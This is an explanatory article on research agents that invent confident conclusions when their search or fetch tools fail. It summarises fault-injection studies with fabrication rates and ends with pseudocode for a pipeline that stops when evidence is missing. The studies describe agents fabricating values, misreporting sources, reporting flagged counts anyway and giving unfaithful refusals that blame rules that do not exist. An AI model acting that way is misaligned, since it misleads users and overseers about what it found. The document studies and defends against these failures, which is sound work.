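# Making research agents fail when their sources cannot be fetched, instead of inventing a conclusion

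## How a failed fetch turns into a confident conclusion

A research agent is a language model that calls search and fetch tools over several steps and then writes an answer or report. People ask these agents for things that used to take an afternoon with a search engine, such as a statistic, a comparison of suppliers, or a summary of a drug's trials. Without tools, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) observes that live readings, current statuses and records in private systems change after training ends, and that a model can get them only through a tool.

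A research agent's tools sometimes return nothing because a server is down, a site blocks automated visitors, or a document requires a subscription. The agent then has a question and an instruction to answer it, but no evidence. It can report that it found nothing. It can also write a conclusion anyway, in the same confident prose it would have used if it had read the sources, so readers can't tell that the evidence is missing.

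### The steps of a retrieval pipeline

A retrieval pipeline is the code and model calls that take a question through search, fetching, parsing and selection to a written conclusion. Products differ in which steps they assign to code and which to the model, but the order varies little. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the developer documentation for the tool Claude models use to open web pages, describes a typical run in which the model searches, picks the most promising results, fetches their full text and writes an analysis with citations. Each step can go wrong, often without producing an error.

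The trouble can start when the model turns a request into search queries, because requests are often ambiguous. "Emissions" may mean only what a company's own plants give off, or it may include those of its suppliers and customers. If the model picks the wrong meaning, no error appears, and every later step works on the wrong problem.

Search returns a list of URLs with a line or two of text from each page. The list can be empty, or full of pages about another company with a similar name. The snippets look like evidence, so the model may write from them without opening a page.

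A fetch is one attempt to obtain the content of a source, such as a web page, a file or a database record. Most visible errors occur at this step. Anthropic lists eight error codes for its fetch tool, covering malformed addresses, addresses longer than 250 characters, blocked domains, pages that return a web error, rate limits, file types other than text and PDF, too many fetches in one request, and internal faults. The tool also caches pages, so it may return an older version than the one now online, and none of the error codes covers this.

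Parsing turns the fetched content into plain text. Many sites send an almost empty page and build the visible content afterwards with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Anthropic's tool did not support such pages as of early 2026, according to the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, an informal set of trials, reports that a long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a drop-down menu, though the model correctly worked out what was missing and why. In another trial, the tester capped the content at 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models measure text, and the page broke off among the site's navigation links, before the tutorial had begun. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page takes about 25,000 tokens.

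Selection then discards most of what parsing produced. The newer version of Anthropic's tool lets the model write code that filters a page before any of it enters the context window, the text the model can draw on at one time. This saves money, but a filter that selects the wrong heading discards the table the model needs. The model then writes using only what the earlier steps passed along, and it may have no sign that anything is missing.

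### How an error becomes ordinary text

In most programs, a failed operation raises an exception, and the program halts if no code catches it. Agent software is designed to catch it. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that connects language models to tools, and *Errors*, a page of its developer documentation, describes how this works. When a tool's code throws an exception, the software library catches it and puts its message as text in an otherwise successful reply, with a flag named isError set to true. The model receives that text. The standard also has protocol errors, which go to the surrounding application and never reach the model, but a tool can raise one only when it needs the user to visit a web address. Anthropic's fetch tool follows the same pattern. When a fetch fails, the interface returns status 200, the web's code for success, and puts the error in the response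 body.

There is a good reason to return errors to the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal to change the Model Context Protocol standard, argues that a model that receives the error message can correct its own call and finish the task without human help. In an example from the documentation, a model requests a note named "drafts" that does not exist. The reply lists the only note that does, "welcome", and the model requests that instead. This works well for a mistaken name, but when a server is down, the error contains no such hint. The program running the model has still received a reply, so nothing makes it stop. Its code could check the error flag, but isn't required to.

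What happens next depends on the model, which has been instructed to answer. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found none that specified what the model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. An agent typically runs in a loop that ends when the model produces text instead of another tool call. The loop ends whether that text admits the failure or gives an invented figure, and either way the program finishes as if it had succeeded.

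*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, rather than after many attempts, and builds its answer on it. In one case, an agent had to total a company's revenue, but a truncated read returned half the rows and no error. The agent added up those rows and reported $32,000 as the total across all rows, when the right total was $48,750. Nothing in its answer would have shown a reader that rows were missing.

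### Five addresses and no figure

Suppose a user asks an agent for the 2025 greenhouse-gas emissions of Corvane Cement, a fictional company. The true figure, 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, is in a table on page 61 of the annual report. The agent tries five web addresses.

| Address | What comes back | Status | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's sustainability page | Nothing within the time limit | Timeout | Signalled |
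| National emissions register | A refusal | 403 (forbidden) | Signalled |
| Commercial data provider | A login page | 200 (success) | Unsignalled |
| Public emissions database | A search result with no records | 200 (success) | Unsignalled |
| Annual report, as a PDF | The first 40 pages | 200 (success) | Unsignalled |

A failed fetch is a signalled failure if its result reports the failure, such as a timeout or a server error, and an unsignalled failure if its result is marked as a success but holds no usable content. Sethi and colleagues, who draw this distinction, make "usable" depend on the question. They set *V<sub>q</sub>*(*z*) to 1 when the returned content *z* contains valid and usable data for the question *q*, and to 0 when it does not. The forty pages of Corvane's report score 1 for the question of who chairs the company and 0 for the question of its emissions. A status code can't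 express this difference because the server that sends it has no information about the question.

The empty search result is the most ambiguous of the five. The database may be broken, or it may be working and have no entry for Corvane. Neither case is evidence of the company's emissions, but a model can treat the missing record as a zero and report that Corvane emitted nothing. Sethi and colleagues group this error with fabrication. The failures also differ in whether a retry can help. Kaynar and colleagues separate transient faults, such as timeouts, which may clear on a retry, from persistent ones, such as a denied permission or a truncated result, which recur every time.

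The agent still has to write an answer. The forty pages it has include the 2024 emissions figure, 3.8 million tonnes, and a remark by the chair that emissions fell again in 2025. From these it can produce a fabrication, which is an answer stated as fact that the retrieved material does not support: "Corvane Cement emitted 3.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, a fall of 5% on the previous year, according to its annual report." It may list all five addresses underneath as sources.

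A failed fetch can produce a memory answer, which comes from the model's training instead of a retrieved source. If the training data included a news item about Corvane's results, the model may correctly write "Corvane Cement emitted 3.5 million tonnes in 2025".

An unfaithful refusal gives no answer and blames a rule or limit that was not the real cause. For example, an agent that could not load a company's site might say, "I am not able to provide emissions data for individual companies." The user concludes that the agent is forbidden to help and doesn't think to try again in an hour, when the site may be back.

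An honest failure also gives no answer, but it accurately reports what the agent could not retrieve. For example, the agent might write, "I could not find the 2025 figure. The company's site timed out, the national register refused the request, the data provider's page requires a login, and the emissions database returned no record. The copy of the annual report I received cuts off after page 40, but it gives 3.8 million tonnes for 2024." The user then knows where to look. Sethi and colleagues also allow for a hedged answer, which gives a value with a warning, but almost no response in their data took that form.

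### False answers and unsupported ones

The figure of 3.6 million tonnes is false, and although 3.5 million is correct, nothing the agent retrieved supports it. The two sentences look equally credible to a reader. If the agent presents the figure it remembered as a finding, without saying where it came from, that answer is also a fabrication even though it is correct. The reader can't check it, and the agent would have reported an outdated figure just as confidently. An answer labeled "from memory, unverified" is not a fabrication, because it doesn't imply that the sources support it.

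Whether the evidence supports an answer also depends on how much the answer claims. The $32,000 in the revenue example was a correct sum of the rows that arrived, but those rows did not support a claim about all the rows.

Researchers handle the distinction differently, which affects what their numbers mean. Kaynar and colleagues compare each final answer with a known correct one and count it as fabricated if it asserts "wrong or unsupported values". Sethi and colleagues made up every account, patient and flight in their tests so that no model could know the answer beforehand, and Kaynar and colleagues likewise run their agents on files and databases built for the purpose. Both designs measure invention cleanly, but for the same reason they reveal little about answers from memory, which are presumably much more common when the question is about a real company and the agent searches the open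 web.

Telling the Corvane answers apart requires evidence that the model did not write. The pipeline's code can supply it by keeping a retrieval record, which is a log of every fetch, its status and the content returned. A provenance check tests whether a claim or citation in the answer traces back to content in that record. The 3.6 million figure appears nowhere in the forty pages, so even a crude search of the record would catch it. If the agent had given 3.8 million as the figure for 2025, the same search would have found the number and passed it.

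### Fail-safe defaults and fail-fast modules

A system fails closed when it stops and reports failure because a required condition is not met, and it fails open when it continues as though the condition were met. For a research agent, the condition is having usable evidence. The preference for failing closed is much older than language models and comes from two rather different problems in computer engineering.

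In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting information listed "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles, crediting a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The principle is that a system should deny access unless a rule grants it. They argued that mistakes are easier to notice in such a system, because a fault tends to shut out someone who should have access, and this is quickly discovered. If the system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, a fault tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may never be noticed in normal use.

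The same asymmetry holds for research agents. A pipeline that writes only when it holds evidence will err by refusing, and a user who wanted a figure notices that at once. But when a pipeline writes unless it has detected a failure, its errors reach the user as figures, and the user sees no reason to complain. This is only an analogy, because Saltzer and Schroeder expressly set aside accidental failures of components and programs as a separate matter of reliability. They also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Doing nothing is unsafe for some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, and Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, has argued that denying access may no longer suffice as the safe default for connected cars and planes.

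The other problem was accidental failure. The classic text on it, Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), analysed failure reports from more than 2,000 fault-tolerant systems made by Tandem Computers, where Gray was an engineer. These systems ran for years between failures, while conventional ones ran for a week or two, partly because of their fail-fast modules. A fail-fast module either works correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. It routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. University of Notre Dame's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives programmers similar advice. A function that copies files should not spend an hour silently retrying, because in layered software each layer should define its failure conditions and fail when they occur.

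Gray designed modules to stop when they failed so that the system could carry on. He defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing and availability as doing the right thing within the time allowed. He achieved availability through spare parts and retries. By his calculation, two discs that each fail about once a year will run for more than a thousand years before both are down at once. He also conjectured that most faults in mature software are transient, so a failed operation usually succeeds on the second try. A fetch tool that promptly reports a timeout, so that the agent can try another source, is fail-fast in Gray's sense. Halting Corvane's whole inquiry at the first timeout would be a much stronger measure, which Gray's paper does not directly support.

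Fail-fast design also assumes that a module can detect its own fault. In ACM Queue, Pat Helland describes "gray failures", in which a server or part of a network keeps running instead of failing fast. The data provider's login page is a similar case. The server was up and promptly returned a success code, but the reply was useless.

There are three competing views on how to handle these failures. One is that code should stop the task whenever usable evidence is missing, even though this will sometimes stop a task when the agent had enough evidence to answer correctly. Another is that the pipeline should correct the agent and let it continue. Kaynar and colleagues do this with a monitor that checks answers against tool outputs and sends back instructions instead of blocking. The third is to rely on the model to report the failure, provided that its prompt gives it a way to do so. For example,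 Sethi and colleagues require a line before each answer in which the model states whether retrieval succeeded or failed.

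## What agents do when retrieval fails

To measure fabrication, researchers break an agent's tools on purpose and grade what the agent writes afterwards, a method called fault injection. Sethi and colleagues gave a model one question and a tool that could never answer it, so any value the model stated was unsupported. Kaynar and colleagues instead gave agents longer tasks, broke one tool call in each, and left another route to the right answer.

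Both groups found that agents fabricate most when a failed call returns something that resembles data. Their results differ for explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues saw no fabrication after a timeout or server error under their main prompt, while Kaynar and colleagues saw it in roughly 6 to 15% of runs, depending on the error. If Sethi and colleagues' result held everywhere, a pipeline could prevent nearly all fabrication after failed calls by reporting every failure to the model as an explicit error.

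### A lookup that cannot succeed

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 test items, spread evenly over 16 fictional internal systems and eight kinds of tool failure. Each item asks for one exact value, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The test program forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, lets it call again on the next two, and then forbids further calls. Every call returns the same useless result, so retrying can't help.

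The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, run with a short prompt of the kind a business might deploy, instructing it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A larger Gemini model then sorted the responses into fabrications, hedged answers, unfaithful refusals and honest reports. The larger model also received the tool's description, because a refusal such as "I am not able to access account balances" is false only if the tool can look up balances. In 336 items, the question asked for something outside the tool's description, so that sort of refusal would be true. Sethi and colleagues left those items out of their main results.

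Of the remaining 688 responses, 14.10% were dishonest, meaning they were either fabrications (13.95%) or unfaithful refusals. The dishonesty rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

| Failure | What the tool returned | Signalled? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | A "[REDACTED]" marker in place of the value | No | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Malformed text in place of the value | No | 23.3% |
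| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | No | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | A response without the needed field | No | 14.0% |
| Empty | No data | No | 8.1% |
| Truncated | A response that stops before the value | No | 3.5% |
| Server error | An error status | Yes | 0.0% |
| Timeout | An error status | Yes | 0.0% |

Each row covers 86 responses. With zero cases in the 172 signalled failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, but chance can't explain the gap between that and the rates in the upper rows.

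For the 45.3% figure, Sethi and colleagues also count a response as a fabrication if it passes the unusable content along as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A reader would distrust that sentence at once, but not one with an invented balance of $4,182.30. The top two rows therefore probably overstate how often a reader would be deceived.

The prompt mattered less than the type of failure. When Sethi and colleagues removed the instruction to rely on the tool, the dishonest rate fell only to 10.17%. With the default prompts from three open-source agent frameworks, the rate was 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI, whose wording most firmly requires a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test, in which the model responded to a prepared transcript instead of making live calls, so they aren't strictly comparable with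 the others. Three other models fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

### A task with a way around the fault

The agents in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues had eight tools, which operated on real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls, and the agent could take up to 20 steps. Software between the agent and its tools broke the first call to a chosen target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on a retry half the time. The other six faults persisted, so the agent had to find the data elsewhere or report that it could not.

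Four agents attempted every task three times under each fault that applied to it, for 2,100 faulted runs. The "honest failure" category here is broader than "honest report" in the lookup test because it includes runs that ended with no answer.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
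| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

How often an agent succeeds is a poor guide to how often it fabricates when it fails. Haiku got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek, but when it didn't get the right answer, it fabricated about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek. The small Llama model failed on four runs in five but fabricated in only a third of those failures, less often than Haiku.

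| Fault | Signalled? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Yes | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Yes | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Failed command | Yes | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
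| Not found | Yes | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for partial data is probably too low, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs in the average where the fault fired but changed nothing. This happened in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example because the call returned a single row that could not be cut.

One paper concludes that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In its analysis, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, so knowing the fault and the model does little to help predict whether a particular run will end in a fabrication.

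The two experiments also seem to contradict each other on truncation. It was the least harmful unsignalled failure in the lookup test, at 3.5%, but partial data, which includes truncated results, was the most harmful fault in the longer tasks, at 38.3%. The results differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the response before the requested value, which left the model nothing to put in the answer, whereas a model can still add up half the rows of a sales table and report an incomplete total. The first forty pages of the Corvane report are closer to the sales table, because they include last year's emissions and a remark that emissions fell again.

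*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for injecting faults into tool responses, found a similar divide between errors and bad data. It tested five agent configurations against twelve fault types. Average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for the four tool-execution faults, and from 4.2 to 5.2 for the four data-quality faults.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often after few retries than after many. On persistent faults, agents that repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. With the two faults that return damaged data, agents repeated the faulted call no more than once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues base their account of silent ingestion on these figures.

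The comparison by number of retries is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns damaged data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with damaged data tend to land in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Among permission and login errors alone, agents fabricated at about the same rate (11 to 15%) however often they retried. Retrying is probably a sign that an agent has already noticed the failure, rather than something that makes it more honest.

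In a better test, the agents acted without first writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. That fits silent ingestion well, since an agent that writes "this result looks incomplete" has a chance to stop before using it. Another experiment, which changed only the returned content, also supports this explanation.

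Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, directly measured whether agents notice faulty tool results. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call returned either an error or a plausible wrong value. A grading model then read the call, its result and the agent's next words, without knowing whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general wariness rather than recognition of the wrong value.

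Noticing a fault made less difference than one would hope. When Kraishan held the type of fault constant, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to reach the same end state as in a run without faults, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for the model. An agent that only reads a wrong value may leave the end state unchanged and still include that value in its report.

The same experiment complicates the case for written reasoning. Reasoning models, which think at length before they respond, noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts. The gap may be partly an artefact, because an agent that spotted an anomaly but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The two studies also tested different kinds of reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning that an agent writes openly as it works, while Kraishan compared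 models with and without a separate thinking phase. Neither result supports assuming that a reasoning model will catch bad data.

### Why the experiments disagree on explicit errors

Sethi and colleagues conclude that agents honestly report the errors they receive. This is a fair reading of their data, but the longer tasks show that it does not hold for agents in general.

In the lookup test, a model whose lookup fails has no other material from which to build an answer, and the true data never appear. An agent halfway through a longer task has other files and earlier results, and it can assemble a wrong answer from this material. It also has perhaps a dozen steps left, in which it may come across the true data. *SSCBench* (2026), a critique of fault-injection tests, points out that later tool calls may contradict the injected error in time, too late or never. Two runs can therefore have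 the same fault and the same outcome even though the agents had different information.

Grading explains another part of the gap. Kaynar and colleagues count a run as a fabrication if the agent states any wrong value as fact. This includes a run where the agent hits a timeout, retries successfully, and then adds up the wrong column, even though the timeout didn't cause the mistake. They also ran each task without a fault, but their outcome tables cover only the faulted runs, so a reader can't subtract the ordinary error rate. The lookup test doesn't have this problem, because there is no correct value for the model to find and no arithmetic to get wrong.

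The choice of models may also explain the difference between the two experiments. None of the four agents in the longer tasks was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they differed greatly from one another. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced the data with an explicit denial, DeepSeek never fabricated, while the small Llama model did so in 33% of runs. Weak models clearly raise the average fabrication rate, but Kaynar and colleagues did not run the lookup test, and no one has run Gemini 2.5 Flash on their tasks, so the three explanations can't be separated. Together, the two experiments show at most that an explicit error greatly reduces fabrication in simple lookups and protects against it less in longer work.

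### How far graders agree

All these rates depend on someone, usually another language model, deciding what counts as a fabrication. Researchers check such decisions with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

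Kaynar and colleagues first asked two models to sort runs by behaviour, with categories such as retry loops, drift from the goal and fabrication. On a sample of 216 runs, the two models chose the same category 67% of the time (κ = 0.58). When the same models compared each run's final answer with the correct one and labelled the run correct, fabricated or honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs (κ = 0.91). Sorting by behaviour takes much more judgement than checking a number against an answer key, because a single run may loop, drift and fabricate, and the grader must decide which behaviour matters most.

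Kraishan also got better agreement with coarser labels. The original labels separated agents that did not react to a fault, agents that acknowledged it, and agents that noticed it but explained it away. A human coder and the grading model agreed poorly on these (κ = 0.47). Agreement rose to 0.69 when the labels recorded only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The lookup test's four labels have a reported kappa of 0.89, which would make them about as reliable as grading against an answer key. But that figure comes from a sample of 30 items and one human annotator, and the grading model belongs to the same family as the model under test. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

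High agreement also doesn't mean that the graders are measuring the right thing. Two graders can agree that a revenue total of $32,000 is wrong without knowing whether the agent invented it, miscalculated it or trusted a truncated file. Graders who use an answer key will also pass a correct answer that the agent took from memory, and ordinary research questions have no answer key.

### Answers from memory

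These experiments use invented data, so agents cannot answer from memory. Two other studies examine what agents do when their memory conflicts with their tools' results, or when memory is all they have left.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a paper presented at the ICML 2026 workshops, tested 19 models on 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Despite the benchmark's name, the tool worked in every task, but it returned a value chosen to contradict what a model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its value in 86.33% of tasks, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 47.32%.

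For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the most common failure was not calling the tool, which happened in 12 to 29% of tasks. Ignoring a value the tool had returned was rarer. Seventeen of the models did so in less than 6% of tasks, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and the 8B version in 30%. This happened most in finance, perhaps because models have memorized many plausible prices. No model invented extra details in more than 2.5% of tasks.

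Soni excluded two other models from the ranking because they made no valid tool calls. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. A pipeline that checks only an answer's wording would treat those answers as sourced.

*ToolFailBench* therefore provides direct evidence only about how faithfully models use the results they receive, not about failed fetches. The closest evidence on how agents use memory when a fetch fails comes from Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They built a search index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and ran 557 questions with and without the articles that contained the answers. In the runs without those articles, they also filtered out any other passage that contained the answer, so an agent could be right only from memory.

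An ordinary search tool returns the five best matches even when none are relevant, so the failure is unsignalled. In a second condition, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table gives the average for the two sets of questions, with the articles removed. "Wrong" includes some hedged answers.

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary search | Abstained, failure reported | Wrong, ordinary search | Wrong, failure reported | Right from memory, failure reported |
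|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% | 5% |

The two Qwen models almost always abstained once the tool reported the failure, much as the lookup test would predict. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, hardly changed their behavior. Opus answered more than nine questions in ten and was wrong about as often as it was right. Under ordinary search, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from one of the irrelevant passages.

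Search-R1 is a small model trained specifically to search. In 72% of its wrong runs after a reported failure, its reasoning included a finding that it had never seen. In one case, it wrote "I found out that" after four refused requests in a row. Its training had rewarded exact matches with the right answer and never rewarded "unknown".

This is the clearest evidence that an explicit error is not enough. It does not establish that the newest models fabricate answers 90% of the time, however. The questions come from public collections about Wikipedia topics, and a large model can answer many of them without retrieval. The basic setup also did not tell the agents to answer only from what they retrieved. Chandradevan and colleagues scored answers by matching text, which marks some correct answers as wrong, so they treat their error rates as upper limits. Even so, when a system prompt told Sonnet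 and Opus to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, their abstention rate rose to only 17.3%.

The stronger model's failures are harder for users to spot. When Qwen3-8B answers a question that its search could not support, it is nearly always wrong, so a few spot checks would reveal the problem. Opus is right often enough to earn users' trust, but it would also answer a question about last quarter's figures from memory, which may not include them.

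### Agents on the open web

Chandradevan and colleagues broke a search index rather than a browser. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Corvane example, in which five addresses failed. Each of its 855 tasks sends a web agent to a page it can't open because of a dead link, a login, a paywall, a rate limit or some other barrier. Some tasks run in a simulated web and others replay barriers from real sites. The barriers last for the whole task, so waiting or retrying doesn't remove them.

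The correct response depends on what else the agent can reach. If an identical copy exists, such as an archived page, the agent must find it and answer from it. If only a different version exists, such as the preprint of a published article, the agent may use it but must say so. If neither is available, the agent must give no answer and correctly identify the barrier. The simulated web also contains look-alikes, pages with a similar title or topic that are not the requested work. Each source holds a different answer, so Liu and colleagues can tell which page the agent used.

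Average success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. The failures included giving up too early, retrying repeatedly, breaking a site's access rules and accepting the wrong page, so the drop does not measure how often agents fabricated. Accepting a look-alike page is still a serious failure, because the agent reports a figure that appears in a real source, but not in the source the user asked for.

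These failures also occur when developers don't inject them. *MiroFlow* (2026), which describes an open-source framework for deep research agents, reports that agents often mistake technical errors for missing data and then produce "hallucinated responses". One of its examples includes repeated 403 errors from several sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists dead links and pages with unreadable video or interactive content among the errors it classifies. Neither paper reports how often a failed fetch leads to an invented claim.

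No published experiment appears to have made both search and fetch fail in an agent that writes a full, cited report, and then counted the invented claims. Such a report may depend on dozens of fetches. A second source could correct an error from a bad one, or the agent could repeat an early error in every later paragraph. The single-answer experiments can't show which is more common.

The failures in these tests are also not much like those on the web. The tools in the lookup test return a few lines of structured data, and Sethi and colleagues caution that their results do not describe how failures are distributed in the real world. Neither the eight failures in the lookup test nor the nine in the longer tasks include a login page returned with a success code or a long page that contains only menus.

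The headline rate depends heavily on that missing distribution. The 14.10% figure is an average over eight kinds of failure in equal numbers, six of them unsignalled. The average for those six alone is 18.8%. The same model would be dishonest after about 2% of failures in a pipeline where nine in ten failed fetches were timeouts and server errors, and after about 17% where nine in ten were unsignalled.

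## The case for stopping the task in code

The agents in these experiments could fabricate answers only because the program around them still prompted them for one after retrieval had failed. When a pipeline has no usable evidence for a question, the simplest remedy is for its code to skip the call to the model that writes the answer and return an error to the user.

If the program stops before calling the model when sources cannot be fetched, no model can invent an answer, including future ones. Stopping there also prevents answers from memory and unfaithful refusals. A prompt may make a model less likely to invent a figure, but how much less depends on the model. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly kept answering even when the prompt used by Chandradevan and colleagues told them to abstain.

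### Advice and enforcement compared

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested whether it matters which part of the system acts on a detected failure. Agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. The catalogue's server was faulty and might, for example, ignore one condition and return a plausible but wrong count with a success code. The harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls, could send extra queries to check whether a count was possible.

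In one comparison, a separate model judged each count, with or without seeing the results of the extra queries. The harness either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or used it to block the count. The table gives the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong answer, averaged over seven open-weight models. With no safeguard, the share was 74.0%.

| What the judge saw | Verdict given as advice | Verdict enforced by code |
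|---|---|---|
| The count alone | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The count and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking and evidence of the fault each did almost nothing without the other. In 77.4% of the runs that the better-informed judge flagged, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. The agents had registered the problem, since their average stated confidence after a plain warning from the harness was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

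The full system, SilentGuard, needs no judge. Its harness withholds any count that fails the check. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, with no model above 4%, and accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. A prompt that combined a warning with permission to answer "cannot be determined" left 18.2% of answers wrong on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. A developer who relies on the prompt must therefore retest it with every new model.

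Newer models still have the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs without a safeguard and in none with SilentGuard. The warning with permission to abstain worked well for Sol (2.3% wrong) but poorly for its sister models Terra (35.9%) and Luna (45.1%). When Dip and colleagues told the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. When the harness ran the check, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

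These results come from wrong counts, not from pages that failed to load. The 1.7% applies only to faults the check was built to catch. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote afterwards, the harness reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers fell by half. SilentGuard works by abstaining and rarely recovers the right figure. When a request times out or is refused, the reply itself shows the failure, so enforcement should be easier than in this experiment.

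### A pipeline that stops

In the design below, gathering evidence and writing are separate steps. Every fetch returns a typed result, which is one of a fixed set of values that a program can act on without interpreting prose.

```
OUTCOMES: USABLE, EMPTY, DENIED, TRANSIENT, UNREADABLE

fetch(source, question):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        record.start(question, source)       # before the request goes out
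        reply   = request(source)            # or the exception it raised
        outcome = classify(reply, question)
        record.finish(outcome, reply)
        if outcome is not TRANSIENT: leave the loop
        wait, longer each time
    return outcome, plus the content if USABLE

research(task):
    for each question in task:
        results  = fetch every source found for the question
        evidence = the USABLE results
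        question.answerable = meets_minimum(question, evidence)

    if no fetch was USABLE:
        raise AllSourcesFailed(failure_report(record))
    if a required question is not answerable:
        raise RequiredQuestionFailed(failure_report(record))

    for each answerable question:
        model.write(question, its evidence)
    return the written answers and failure_report(record)
```

The search call goes through the same steps because a search engine can also time out. The five addresses in the Corvane example would give these outcomes.

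| Outcome | Example | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | The report's first 40 pages, for the question of who chairs Corvane | Passes the content to the writing model |
| Empty | The emissions database, which has no record for Corvane | Tries another source |
| Denied | The register's 403 and the data provider's login page | Tries another source without retrying |
| Transient error | The timeout on the company's site | Retries, then tries another source |
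| Unreadable | The same 40 pages, for the question of 2025 emissions | Withholds the content and tries another source |

Most of the difficulty lies in `classify`. A pipeline that checked only status codes would count three of Corvane's five sources as usable.

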